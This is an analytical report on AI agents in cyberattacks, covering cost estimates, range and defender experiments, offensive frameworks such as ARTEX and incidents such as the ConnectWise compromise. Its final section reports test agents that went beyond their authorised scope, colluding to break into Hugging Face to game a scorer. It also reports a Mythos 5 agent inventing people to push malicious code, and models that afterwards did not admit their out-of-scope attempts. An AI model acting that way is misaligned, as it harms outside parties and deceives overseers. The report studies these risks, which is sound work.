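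A weaker model can sometimes cost an attacker less per success. According to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, a range test with 100 million tokens cost AISI about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. At $1.19 per attempt, a model that succeeded once in about 2,800 attempts would match the example's cost of $3,360 per success. But a low price doesn't help an attacker if the model never succeeds, as GPT-5.6 Sol never did on Zero Energy.

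All these figures leave out most of the costs of a real operation. Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges* lists developing the agent and adapting it to a target among the costs such calculations miss. AISI, as Mathur quotes it, names other barriers: the models' safeguards and monitoring, getting into the network, and avoiding or outpacing its defenders. A thief also has to turn the stolen data into money without getting caught. Each failed attempt might alert the victim or lead the AI company to close the attacker's account.

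The calculation also uses the median cost of a run as the average, which understates the average if a few runs take much longer than the rest. The $3,360 is best read as the token bill for an attack under one assumption, not the price of breaking into a company.

### From a simulation to a defended network

A realistic success rate has to account for the ways a company's network differs from a simulation, including its size. *RangeFactory* (2026) tested four agents on matched versions of the same attacks in networks of different sizes. From the smallest versions to the largest, the success rate fell by about 10 percentage points, while median tool calls rose by 51% to 74% and median time by 71% to 84%. Each agent had at most an hour per run, so some runs may have failed because time ran out. These results suggest that, at least at this scale, extra machines mainly increase the time and tool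 calls an attack needs rather than prevent it.

Real software also differs from test software in that nobody has planted a flaw in it for the agent to find. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* warns that when a test uses a published flaw, the model may succeed partly by recalling it. It therefore uses current software and devices and gives the model only an objective. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

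GPT-6 Astra also found several zero-day flaws. One, in a widely used database system, would let an attacker with network access to the server run commands on it. Another was in a common browser, but Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox, which isolates web content from the rest of the computer. A real attacker would have needed a second flaw to escape the sandbox.

These results are strong evidence that the model can find new ways into real products. However, neither model solved any challenge in the hardest category, and Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. GPT-6 Astra's perfect record on Zero Energy is consistent with this, because the router mistake and the disabled Windows protections had made that network easier to attack.

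Neither of those tests included an active defender. In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) ran 20 experiments in which one AI agent attacked a network while another defended it. The attacker always used Claude Opus 4.6 and imitated one of five state-backed hacking groups. The defender used either Opus 4.6 or alias2-mini, a much smaller model from Alias Robotics, where most of the researchers work. The defender had 30 minutes to prepare, and the attacker then had about five and a half hours.

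The attacker won all ten experiments on a simulated company network, but on a simulated military network the defender won nine and drew the other. Balassone and colleagues conclude that the layout of the network alone determined who won. The military network had strict barriers between its parts, while an attacker who got into the company network could move around it easily.

The layout surely mattered, but the company network also had preset passwords on its equipment and reused passwords across services. The time limit may also have favoured the military defenders. In the team's earlier work, an attacker with no opponent needed about 4 hours to take over the company network and about 48 to take over the military one. Balassone and colleagues argue that more time wouldn't have helped, because the attackers had run out of new approaches and kept repeating the same scans. That may be true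 of Opus 4.6 but not of a model that can experiment for 15 hours. In one military experiment, the attacker captured two machines after the defender's session had ended.

A better defender reduced the damage even when it lost. On the company network, attackers captured an average of 4.6 machines when Opus 4.6 was defending and 9.8 when alias2-mini was. Changing passwords early was particularly effective. But the defenders also harmed themselves. One left a readable password in a file while trying to secure a machine, and another locked itself out. In eight of the ten company experiments, the attacker took over Velociraptor, the defender's own tool for managing machines, and used it to control those machines.

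The defenders took between 8 minutes and more than two hours to detect the attackers they caught, and they never detected three others. One of those three took over the whole company network in 84 minutes. None of the attackers used traditional methods of hiding, such as disguising their traffic. GPT-6 Astra's poor result in evasion is therefore less reassuring, since an attacker may not need that skill against a poorly monitored network.

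The experiments also suggest that no single success rate fits all companies, because the same model succeeded every time on one network and almost never on the other. An estimate of risk would need a success rate for each kind of network and the number of companies that have each kind. The published tests cover too few networks to provide either.

### Defenders have agents too

Any agent that can find a way into a network can also help the network's owner close it. Defenders start with an advantage because they can read their own source code and settings, test their systems before an attacker arrives, and work without hiding. They can also share the benefits with others. For example, Irregular is reporting to the software's makers the flaws that GPT-6 Astra found, and each fix will protect everyone who installs it.

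Some early results support this argument. Stanford CRFM found that Codex and Claude Code were better at defence than at attack on BountyBench. With up to three attempts per task, Codex repaired 90% of the flaws, while the best attacking agent exploited 67.5%. But no agent found more than 12.5% of the flaws, and a defender can't repair a flaw that nobody has found. These figures are from May 2025, and GPT-6 Astra's zero-days suggest that models have since become much better at finding flaws, which helps both attackers and defenders.

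Agents have been less impressive at detecting an intrusion in progress. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) point out that evaluations usually measure how well agents attack when they have generous budgets. They also tested agents on the work of a security operations centre, the team that investigates alarms. They found that spending more on reasoning didn't help with this work the way it helps with attacks, and that success depended more on using tools carefully and finding the right records. An attacker may therefore gain more than a defender from an equal increase in spending.

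Defenders also have to act on what their agents find. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Peter Haigh of the NCSC told organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours instead of days. According to Diario TI, he also said that attacks by the newest models would be detectable, but that detection helps only if defenders react in time. An agent can write a patch in minutes, but the company may need days to check that the patch doesn't break anything, and someone has to know that the vulnerable machine exists.

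Software makers and large organisations are best placed to benefit from defensive agents because they have people who can check the findings and install the fixes. A dental practice that has become worth robbing because attacks are cheap probably has nobody to do either. It will depend on its suppliers to find flaws before an attacker's agent does and to update its software automatically.

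## What autonomous tools have done in real attacks

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected the spying campaign mentioned earlier, in which Claude Code did most of the technical work. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a group the company calls GTG-1002 and believes with high confidence to be sponsored by the Chinese state. The attackers targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a small number of cases, according to Anthropic.

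According to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025), the 80 to 90% of the work that Claude Code automated ranged from reconnaissance to gathering the data for removal. The attackers told Claude it was helping authorised testers, and their own software split each intrusion into small tasks that looked like ordinary security work. Anthropic describes Claude as carrying out specific technical actions on the operators' instructions, while the scaffold around it tracked the attack, moved it from one phase to the next and combined the results. Some of the campaign's autonomy therefore came from the scaffold, as with Incalmo.

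People chose the targets and stepped in at what Anthropic estimates were four to six critical points in each attack. They decided, for instance, when to move from reconnaissance to exploitation, whether to use stolen credentials and which data to take. They also had to check the model's work. Anthropic reports that Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally made up data. It claimed to have credentials that didn't work, and it presented publicly available information as a critical discovery. Anthropic calls this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

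The 80 to 90% figure is a share of the technical operations, so it is hard to translate into saved labour. If the operators did only 10 to 20% of the work they would have done without Claude, the same team could attack five to ten times as many organisations. They may have done more than that, because checking whether a password works can take a person longer than the model took to claim that it does.

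### Doubts about the evidence

Outside experts complained that they couldn't check Anthropic's account. The University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* notes that Anthropic published no indicators of compromise, which are traces such as network addresses that other defenders can use to look for the same attacker. According to The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*, the AI researcher Yann LeCun accused Anthropic of "scaring everyone with dubious studies" to get open source models regulated out of existence. A BleepingComputer article, republished by Digitpatrox, quotes the security researcher Daniel Card calling the report "marketing guff". BleepingComputer also asked Anthropic for technical information about the attacks and got no answer.

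LeCun's accusation concerns Anthropic's motives and doesn't show that any particular claim is false. The missing indicators are a more serious problem, because without them outsiders can't confirm the intrusions or look for more victims. Even the indicators wouldn't establish how autonomous the attack was, since a list of network addresses doesn't show whether a person or a model chose the next step. Only Anthropic has the records of prompts and tool calls that could show that. It did volunteer that its model made things up, which a company writing pure marketing might have left out. The campaign very probably happened roughly as Anthropic describes it, but the 80 to 90% figure is the company's own estimate.

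### Frameworks that anyone can download

GTG-1002 had to build its own attack software, but by the autumn of 2026 attackers could download agentic offensive frameworks, which are software packages that use language-model agents to automate stages of an attack. Several of the best-known frameworks began as tools for authorised security testing.

HexStrike AI, released in July 2025, connects a dozen agents to more than 150 existing security tools. Cybernews' *New era begins* reports that attackers were discussing the tool on an underground forum within hours of Citrix disclosing three serious flaws in its networking products. Some claimed to have used it to exploit the flaws, but forum claims are weak evidence.

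ARTEX, released in July 2026 by a developer using the name Autumn-27, has drawn the most attention. According to *ARTEX explained* (Shivam, 2026), an operator gives ARTEX a target and an objective, and it breaks the objective into smaller tasks for specialised agents. The agents run existing security tools and choose their next steps based on the results. The operator can watch on a dashboard and intervene. In the freight company example, an attacker using ARTEX could approve a few decisions or supply only the goal.

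Google's threat intelligence researchers found that frameworks such as Cairn, PentAGI and CyberStrikeAI can exploit simple flaws, write single-use attack code and change tactics based on how the target responds, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns*.

Both criminals and spies use these frameworks. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* (2026) describes a South Korean gang that stole about 8.2 million records from more than 90 organisations, mostly with ARTEX. Police arrested seven suspects. NTN24's *Google lanza preocupante advertencia sobre la IA en manos de ciberdelincuentes* (2026) reports that Google saw Cairn used in intrusions against the US aerospace sector and a platform based on PentAGI used to scan organisations in Asia. Google's analysts saw HexStrike and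 CyberStrikeAI used mostly in experiments.

Reports differ widely on how often the attacks succeed. According to iAfrica, the security company CrowdStrike says that Vapor Panda, a Chinese espionage group, used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations and compromised at least nine. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026) also cites CrowdStrike, but reports that the group breached about 140 targets in 11 days. The lower figure is easier to believe because iAfrica's report separates targets from victims, but it is a minimum and can't be used to calculate a success rate.

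### Why cheap models matter

ARTEX has no model of its own, so the operator connects it to one, which can be Claude or GPT but is usually a cheaper model. Chinese models were the most common on the ARTEX installations that the FBI's alert covers, and DeepSeek's Flash family was used more than any other. The FBI says this is because these models are capable enough, cost little and show no observable guardrails when the user describes the work as penetration testing.

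Anthropic could detect GTG-1002 and cut it off because Claude runs on Anthropic's servers. If an attacker downloads an open-weight model and runs it himself, the developer can't see what he is doing or cut him off. When attempts are cheap, attackers can also afford to fail often.

Some attackers break into a company's cloud account and run models at its expense, which in some cases has cost the victim more than $100,000 in a day. IT-Administrator's *Google warnt* (2026) reports that resellers of stolen access charge between $0.10 and $25 per million tokens. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens, which would cost about $7 at the lowest of these prices and about $1,830 at the highest, though the strongest model probably isn't available at the lowest price. According to The Vanguard USA, Amazon's decoy systems recorded ARTEX agents searching for credentials to AI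 services, in an operation that used the stolen credentials to cover the cost of further searches.

The developer removed ARTEX from GitHub on 8 October 2026 after reports of abuse, but copies, modified versions and a commercial edition remain available. In early November, the security company Check Point identified 2,557 systems that had hosted an ARTEX dashboard, 1,608 of which anyone on the internet could still reach. Infosecurity Magazine cites a broader count by Infrawatch, which tracked 8,105 machines running frameworks of this kind. Both counts include an unknown number of machines run by legitimate testers and exclude any installation behind a firewall.

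### Three alerts in November

The FBI, the NCSC and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published warnings within 18 days of each other. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026) summarises the FBI's warning. The other two are the NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) and CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026).

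| Alert | Period | Organisations affected | Numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI, 13 November | Since at least August 2026 | Ten named sectors, including finance, government, energy and healthcare | About 67,000 people's data taken from South Korean financial institutions; more than 2,250 ConnectWise customer accounts; some intrusions reached privileged access in under three hours |
| NCSC, 24 November | Since September 2026 | Organisations in several sectors | No count of incidents |
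| CISA, 30 November | As of November 2026 | US federal civilian agencies; state, local, tribal and territorial governments; critical infrastructure | "Numerous incidents" |

The alerts are strong evidence that attackers use these frameworks against real organisations. CISA responded to some of the incidents itself, and IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026) reports that some of the incidents known to the NCSC caused downtime or compromised systems. The alerts are much weaker evidence of how common or successful the attacks are, because none of them gives a total or a success rate. The three-hour figure applies to some of the FBI's cases, and the alert gives no figure for a typical case.

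The FBI's figure of 2,250 needs the most care because sources describe it differently. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the ConnectWise compromise "enabled access" to that many customers, but NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat* (2026) describes attempted sign-ins, as does Microsoft, which investigated the attack.

### The ConnectWise compromise

ConnectWise sells software to IT firms that run technology for smaller companies. One of its products, Cloud Backup, copies a company's email and files from Microsoft 365. Each company permits the application to read and write data in its tenant, the company's part of Microsoft's cloud, without a person signing in. Anyone who steals the application's credential can therefore enter the tenant of every company that granted this permission.

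The attackers began with a cruder method, a password spray, which is an automated attempt to guess passwords. They ran it against 327 accounts at eight organisations from 10 to 14 October 2026. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Warns That China-Linked Hackers Unleash AI-Powered Cyberattacks on US Supply Chains* (2026) reports more than 151,000 failed logons and no successful ones.

On 15 October, attackers used a stolen Cloud Backup credential. Help Net Security's *ConnectWise suspends Cloud Backup service after attackers abuse its Microsoft 365 access* (2026) reports that Huntress, a company that monitors smaller businesses for intrusions, saw someone sign in as the backup application to one Microsoft 365 tenant after another, a few seconds apart, between 06:13 and 08:34 that morning. In one tenant, some hours earlier, another ConnectWise application had taken the most powerful administrator role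 and, within about five minutes, created new credentials for two other programs trusted in that tenant. Those credentials were valid until 2028 and would have let the attacker back in after ConnectWise closed the original route.

ConnectWise took Cloud Backup and two related services offline. On 21 October, Microsoft attributed the attack to Storm-0940, a Chinese state-aligned group active since 2021, and said the group had used ARTEX. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft* (2026) reports that ARTEX sped up the group's scanning, password spraying and abuse of application permissions.

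The number of victims is uncertain. Microsoft counted more than 2,250 tenants that the attackers tried to enter. Huntress found sign-in activity from the attackers' address at nearly 1,000 tenants, with more than 300 successes, and confirmed unauthorised access at 162. A successful sign-in doesn't prove that anyone took data. ConnectWise can't see into its customers' tenants, according to iTnews' *Stolen ConnectWise 'SkyKick' credential exposed Microsoft 365 tenants* (2026), so it can't resolve the uncertainty.

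Accounts of the attack's speed also confuse the password spray with the sign-ins that used stolen credentials. The Vanguard USA's *Microsoft ties Storm-0940 and ARTEX AI to ConnectWise attack* (2026) quotes Microsoft as saying that the group tried 2,250 tenants at 2,900 attempts per minute. At that rate, one attempt on each tenant would take 47 seconds, but the sign-ins Huntress saw lasted more than two hours. The 2,900 figure matches the peak rate of the password spray, in which every attempt failed. Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack* reports more than 200 sign-ins with the stolen credentials in under four minutes, or roughly 50 a minute, which is still far too fast for a person at a keyboard.

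An ordinary script could work that fast. The sign-ins went through the tenants in a fixed order, which Huntress took as a sign of "a script working from a target list", and working down a list doesn't require a language model. The reconnaissance and permission changes inside some tenants are a better fit for agents, which could respond to what they found there. The stolen credential opened hundreds of tenants, but public evidence doesn't show how the attackers got it. ConnectWise is an example of an agent discovering a valuable route if an agent found the credential, but if a person stole or bought it, the agents only sped up the use of a route they had been given.

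### The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions

Even less is known about an attack on the UK Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and pensions to millions of people. The department detected the incident on the night of 26 November and took a range of services offline. Two days later, it confirmed a deliberate attempt to gain unauthorised access, according to *U.K.'s biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by a cyberattack* (Pylas, 2026). It had found no evidence that personal data was compromised, and payments continued.

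On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI tools appeared to have enabled the attack. The government has not named the tools or the attackers, and the investigation was still under way when he spoke. His statement is good reason to suspect that AI played a part, but it doesn't establish what the AI did. It is consistent with the attackers using a chatbot to write one email or leaving ARTEX running overnight.

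### Do the tools only make attacks faster?

CISA states that the frameworks let attackers work faster, reach more organisations and try a greater variety of paths, but don't change the techniques attackers use or the vulnerabilities they target.

Most of the evidence suggests that autonomous tools have relied on known attack methods. The NCSC found that the weaknesses were not new and that the tools gave attackers no abilities an ordinary attacker lacked, but that attacks had become faster, more persistent and cheaper. Google's chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, makes nearly the same point in Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*. ConnectWise fits too, since Storm-0940 already regularly used password spraying and added credentials to trusted applications.

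However, a claim that techniques haven't changed can be true even when attackers do something new, because catalogues such as MITRE ATT&CK describe techniques in general terms. Exploiting a flaw in a public-facing application is the same technique whether the flaw is ten years old or newly discovered by the attacker. By this standard, even the Astra models' original research in Zero Energy might count as a series of familiar techniques.

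The claim about vulnerabilities says more, and it has three weak points.

The FBI considers ARTEX particularly good at finding weaknesses in supplier portals, old services and employee tools, which get less attention from security teams. Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) quotes Florian Roth of Nextron Systems, who argues that skilled attackers used to be scarce, so they concentrated on valuable targets and everyone else faced only generic scanning. Agents cost so little to run that attackers can use them to examine every forgotten web address a company owns. The flaw they find may be of a familiar type, but it creates a new risk for the company if no attacker would have looked for it before.

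Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) describes exploit_agent, a system that Google found on an attacker's exposed server. It compares popular web applications before and after a security update, works out which flaw the update fixed, writes an exploit and runs it. The software's maker already knows about the flaw, but the attacker no longer has to wait for a skilled person to publish an exploit, so companies have less time to install the update. According to NTN24, Google thinks models are especially effective at this because they can use the update to locate the flaw, while finding an undiscovered flaw requires a much wider search.

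Zero-days, the last of these, would be the clearest exception to CISA's claim. In *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, Mark0's summary of an earlier Google report mentions zero-day exploits that criminals developed with AI assistance. Google counted an average of 8 zero-day exploits a month in 2025 and 11 in 2026, then 22 in August. The count doesn't show how many involved AI, and one month is too little to establish a trend.

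CISA's claim therefore holds for most of what investigators have seen the frameworks do, but extending it to what AI agents can do would be a mistake. Attackers have little reason to pay for original research while leaked passwords still work, and most of them seem to run models much weaker than GPT-6.2 Astra. If companies fix the easy weaknesses, attackers will have more reason to use agents that can find new ones.

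### Inferring autonomy from traces

Investigators rarely see an agent make a decision. They reconstruct what happened from records that each cover part of an attack.

The developer of a hosted model has the best view of the model's work, because it can read the prompts and tool calls. But the developer doesn't see what the operators discussed among themselves, and it may see only part of the attack. Irregular points out that attackers can divide a campaign among several companies' models, so that each company sees reasonable-looking tasks.

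Evidence from an attacker's own server can include instructions, code and stolen data. The strongest claim of autonomy based on such evidence concerns Exploit_agent. According to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026), Google had not yet seen attackers use fully autonomous pipelines against real targets as of September 2026. In November, it reported that attackers had automated the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities "without a human in the loop for the first time".

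The system automated the path from a software update to a working exploit, but a person had set it up, and a comment in its configuration described it as a pilot. The server also held scripts for moving further into a victim's network, but their presence doesn't show who decided to run them. The victim data shows that somebody broke into websites, but not how many of the break-ins exploit_agent achieved by itself. Business Standard's *Google flags first autonomous AI cyberattack, warns of growing threats* overstates this evidence by calling the incident the first cyberattack without human intervention, while Google still placed fully autonomous attacks in the future.

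The victim usually has the least evidence of whether an agent carried out an attack. Its logs show what reached its systems and when, and investigators look for high speed, activity around the clock and known marks in the attack code. How strongly these signs suggest an agent depends on how often other attacks produce them too. Suppose an investigator initially thinks an agent and an ordinary script are equally likely. If 90% of agent attacks and 80% of scripted ones produce rapid, evenly spaced sign-ins, seeing them raises the probability of an agent only from 50% to 53%. If the log instead shows the attacker hitting an unexpected error and writing new code to get around it within seconds, and this happens in half of agent attacks and 5% of scripted ones, the probability rises from 50% to 91%. The percentages are invented, but they show why speed is poor evidence of autonomy and quick adaptation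 is much better.

Normal automation can also look like an intruder gaining privileges. In about 50 of the organisations Huntress monitors, ConnectWise applications gave themselves administrator roles during the incident. Huntress suspects this was ConnectWise's normal automation, because the events carried the signature of ConnectWise's own software. ConnectWise hasn't confirmed this.

Finally, the victim's logs can't show whether a person was watching the attack without intervening. An operator may read every result on the ARTEX dashboard and let the agent continue because it is doing well, or he may be asleep. The traces would be identical, although the attack depends on his judgement only in the first case.

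### Which attacks become known

The reported incidents aren't a random sample of attacks. Google's researchers say attackers using the frameworks currently give up stealth for speed, and the noisy traffic makes them easier to catch. Suppose 900 of 1,000 agent attacks are noisy and 100 are quiet, and defenders detect half of the noisy ones but only 5% of the quiet ones. They would find 450 noisy attacks and 5 quiet ones. Quiet attacks would be 10% of the total but about 1% of the known cases, so agents would seem noisier than they are.

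The servers that investigators get into also belong to careless attackers. Check Point could read the databases of ten ARTEX installations because their owners had misconfigured them. Competent operators may use the same tools against different targets, with different models and with more or less supervision. The finding that DeepSeek's models dominate could be skewed in the same way, depending on how the FBI's analysts obtained the installations they studied.

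Other biases exaggerate the role of AI. Security companies sell protection against AI attacks, and AI developers gain attention by reporting that their models are powerful. A company that has lost its customers' data may prefer to blame a foreign state's AI rather than how it managed its own credentials. Analysts have also learned to recognise ARTEX, and in July they would have classified some of the attacks they now attribute to it as ordinary automated scanning. Part of the increase since September may therefore come from better recognition.

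Failures are missing from the record as well. A company that an agent scanned and gave up on has no reason to report it and may never have noticed. Without those cases, nobody can calculate the success rate needed to estimate risk. The ARTEX databases that Check Point opened could supply some of the missing data if they record both failed and successful attempts, but only for attackers who left their databases open.

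## When an agent attacks targets nobody assigned

In the attacks described so far, a person chose the victims, no matter how much of the work an agent did. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets, although nobody had asked them to. OpenAI now plans for two routes to severe cyber harm: malicious people using a model, and the model acting without authorisation.

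Suppose the freight company hires a security tester, who tells an agent to reach the customer database and to attack only the company's own network. The agent finds no way in, so it hacks the firm that hosts the company's website, because that firm might have a useful password. The tester approved the goal but not this attack, and no one involved wanted to harm the hosting firm.

### Ability, tendency and opportunity

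An agent has an opportunity to attack the hosting firm if it has a connection to the firm and enough time to use it. Its tendency is how often it tries when it has that opportunity, and its ability is whether it could break in if it tried. If an agent has an opportunity in half of its runs, tries in 10% of those and succeeds in 40% of its attempts, it breaks into an outsider's system in 2% of its runs.

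Time horizons and range scores measure only ability. The models that took over Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range, had no internet access during the test, so even a score of 12 out of 12 there would not show whether an agent attacks outsiders when it gets stuck.

Longer tasks give an agent more opportunities to attack forbidden targets. If an agent with internet access has a 0.5% chance each hour of turning to one, the chance is about 7% over GPT-6.2 Astra's median run of 15.4 hours and about 19% over GPT-6 Astra's median of 42.6 hours. The real rate probably rises during a task, since an agent has little reason to try forbidden routes until the permitted ones have failed.

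An agent's tendency to act outside its assigned scope needs to be tested separately. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model in AISI's cyber evaluations sometimes attempted an out-of-scope or explicitly prohibited action to complete its task. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. When AISI questioned the models afterwards, they often failed to admit the attempt, and they described it as wrong less than half of the time.

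### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents at OpenAI were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. Each task specifies a vulnerability in a program, and the agent has to exploit it and retrieve a flag to prove it got in. To measure what the models could do, OpenAI had switched off the filters that block dangerous cyber activity. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the instructions made clear that agents could use only the specified vulnerability and would fail if they used another approach.

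Starting on 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 of them discovered they could leave one another messages on a shared internal service, and they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. On 10 July, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the public internet and posted them for the others. About 700 agents took part in the attack that followed.

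OpenAI reports that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling part of one server to having administrator-level access in several groups of servers. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion three days later. OpenAI didn't link the intrusion to its own agents until 20 July.

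If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, the attackers were at most 3.5% of the agents. But over 90% of the 533 agents that had already been using the message board for at least four hours joined in. An average rate per agent is a poor guide to this kind of risk, because one agent's discovery gave hundreds of others the same opportunity at once.

METR infers that most of the attackers wanted to learn how ExploitGym's automatic scorer worked so they could get a passing score on tasks they couldn't solve. It examined 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed interest in the scorer and 89 in finding solutions or records of other agents' attempts. Understanding the scorer was the main motive for about 60%, and finding solutions or records was the main motive for about 30%. OpenAI instead reports that the agents were looking for solutions. On either account, they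 attacked a company because it might hold something that would improve a test score.

The attack was also unnecessary. Within hours of setting up the message board, agents had worked out how to produce the correct flags. They didn't simply submit the flags because they believed the scorer would check how they had obtained them, but OpenAI had set up no such check.

Many agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another called the activity malicious and did not take part, but METR found that ethical concerns rarely changed what the agents did. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none tried.

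METR's account of motives is less certain than its counts. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They left much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They warn that it made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading.

### AISI's runs on the open internet

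From 25 to 28 July, AISI had an incident of its own. It ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare an existing cyber range with a new one. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the agents had open internet access so they could download tools, and AISI had disabled the developers' cyber filters. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. AISI's totals give the following distribution.

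| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 went outside the test in 21% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 3%. These rates are rough, because most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent. That agent also left behind accounts and instructions, which later agents found and used. The other five models averaged about nine runs each, which is too few to rule out the same behavior. A model that goes outside the test in 20% of runs has about a 13% chance of staying inside it in all nine.

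In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project. It invented several people and used them to pressure the maintainer, who refused to accept the code. AISI's security team noticed unusual network traffic on 28 July and stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI has found no resulting harm but admits that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

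It is unclear whether the agent understood that it was deceiving real people. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes a passage in which the agent judged that GitHub, the site hosting the project, was probably "genuinely real", but the agent still seems to have treated the developers as part of the exercise. What it understood affects how to describe the model's character, but the maintainer would have received the same malicious code either way.

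### A simulated test of GPT-6 Astra

AISI also tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra in an environment where the forbidden targets were simulated too, so attacking them would not affect anybody. As in July, AISI had switched off the developer's cyber filters. It counted the runs in which a model completed a supply-chain attack, which reaches a target by tampering with software or suppliers the target depends on. Nobody had asked for such an attack, and its targets were out of scope. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that Astra completed one in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%.

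Both percentages would be consistent with 48 runs per model, in which Astra completed 14 attacks and Sol completed 3. If those were the counts, the ranges allowing for sampling error would be about 18% to 43% for Astra and 2% to 17% for Sol, so the difference between them is probably real.

The difference may reflect ability rather than tendency, though, because the count includes only completed attacks. If both models tried in 30% of runs, but Astra finished nearly every attempt and Sol finished one in five, the results would be similar to those observed. The simulation also doesn't show how often Astra would attack real outsiders, since a model that suspects the targets are fictional may treat them differently.

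In OpenAI's own tests, by contrast, Sol left the authorised target in 48% of runs and Astra in none, according to Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. OpenAI concludes that Astra is less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall.

Both results can be right if a model's tendency to misbehave depends on the situation. A developer that has just dealt with one kind of misbehaviour will probably train and test against it, and the model may learn to avoid that kind but not others. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that an absence of observed failures doesn't show that a model is reliable across settings.

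### Why the agents did it

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion before OpenAI knew its agents were involved. That is hard to reconcile with the suspicion among some commentators, mentioned by Pinsent Masons, of a publicity stunt to show off powerful models. AISI is also a government body with no model to sell.

Faulty tasks are a much better explanation. ExploitGym estimates that nobody could exploit the specified vulnerability in 30 to 40% of its tasks. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), but those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to take part.

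AISI made a similar mistake in some of its runs, where the prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't succeed within the rules. But in other runs, agents went outside the test even though they had what they needed to solve it properly. Even when a test isn't faulty, a tester may unknowingly set an agent an impossible task by sending it against a well-defended network.

Human error alone can lead an agent to attack a target nobody assigned, even if the agent has no tendency to break rules. Business Standard describes a test by Irregular in which the name of a fictional target matched a real web address, and a misconfiguration let the model reach the internet. The model mistook the real site for part of the simulation and broke into it.

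Unclear instructions may have contributed to AISI's incident. According to OpenAI, the prompt named the networks the agents could attack and several systems they could not, but it didn't explain how they could use the internet. Clearer wording might have prevented some of the 19 actions, but it wouldn't have been enough at OpenAI, where the agents spent days trying to get around an explicit rule.

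Training is a more likely source of the pressure to succeed at any cost. OpenAI reviewed the training of the research model that drove the Hugging Face attack and found that the training had sometimes rewarded similar conduct. In one task, an agent was supposed to recreate a software library without seeing it, but it obtained the original, copied it and received a reward. Forbidden probing of the surrounding systems also became more common during part of the training. OpenAI was reviewing its own model, and METR's investigation didn't cover training. The Decoder reports that METR wants such inquiries to establish whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would address the cause.

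The missing safeguards mattered. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI gave models the software and standing instructions that it uses in its public programming agent, and their tendency to compromise out-of-scope systems during ExploitGym fell to less than 1% of its former level. But a small rate can still produce many incidents. If the former level was 30%, a rate just under 1% of that would mean almost 3,000 incidents in a million runs. Filters that block an attack may also leave the underlying tendency unchanged, so it could reappear when somebody runs the model without them, as developers and evaluators regularly do to measure ability.

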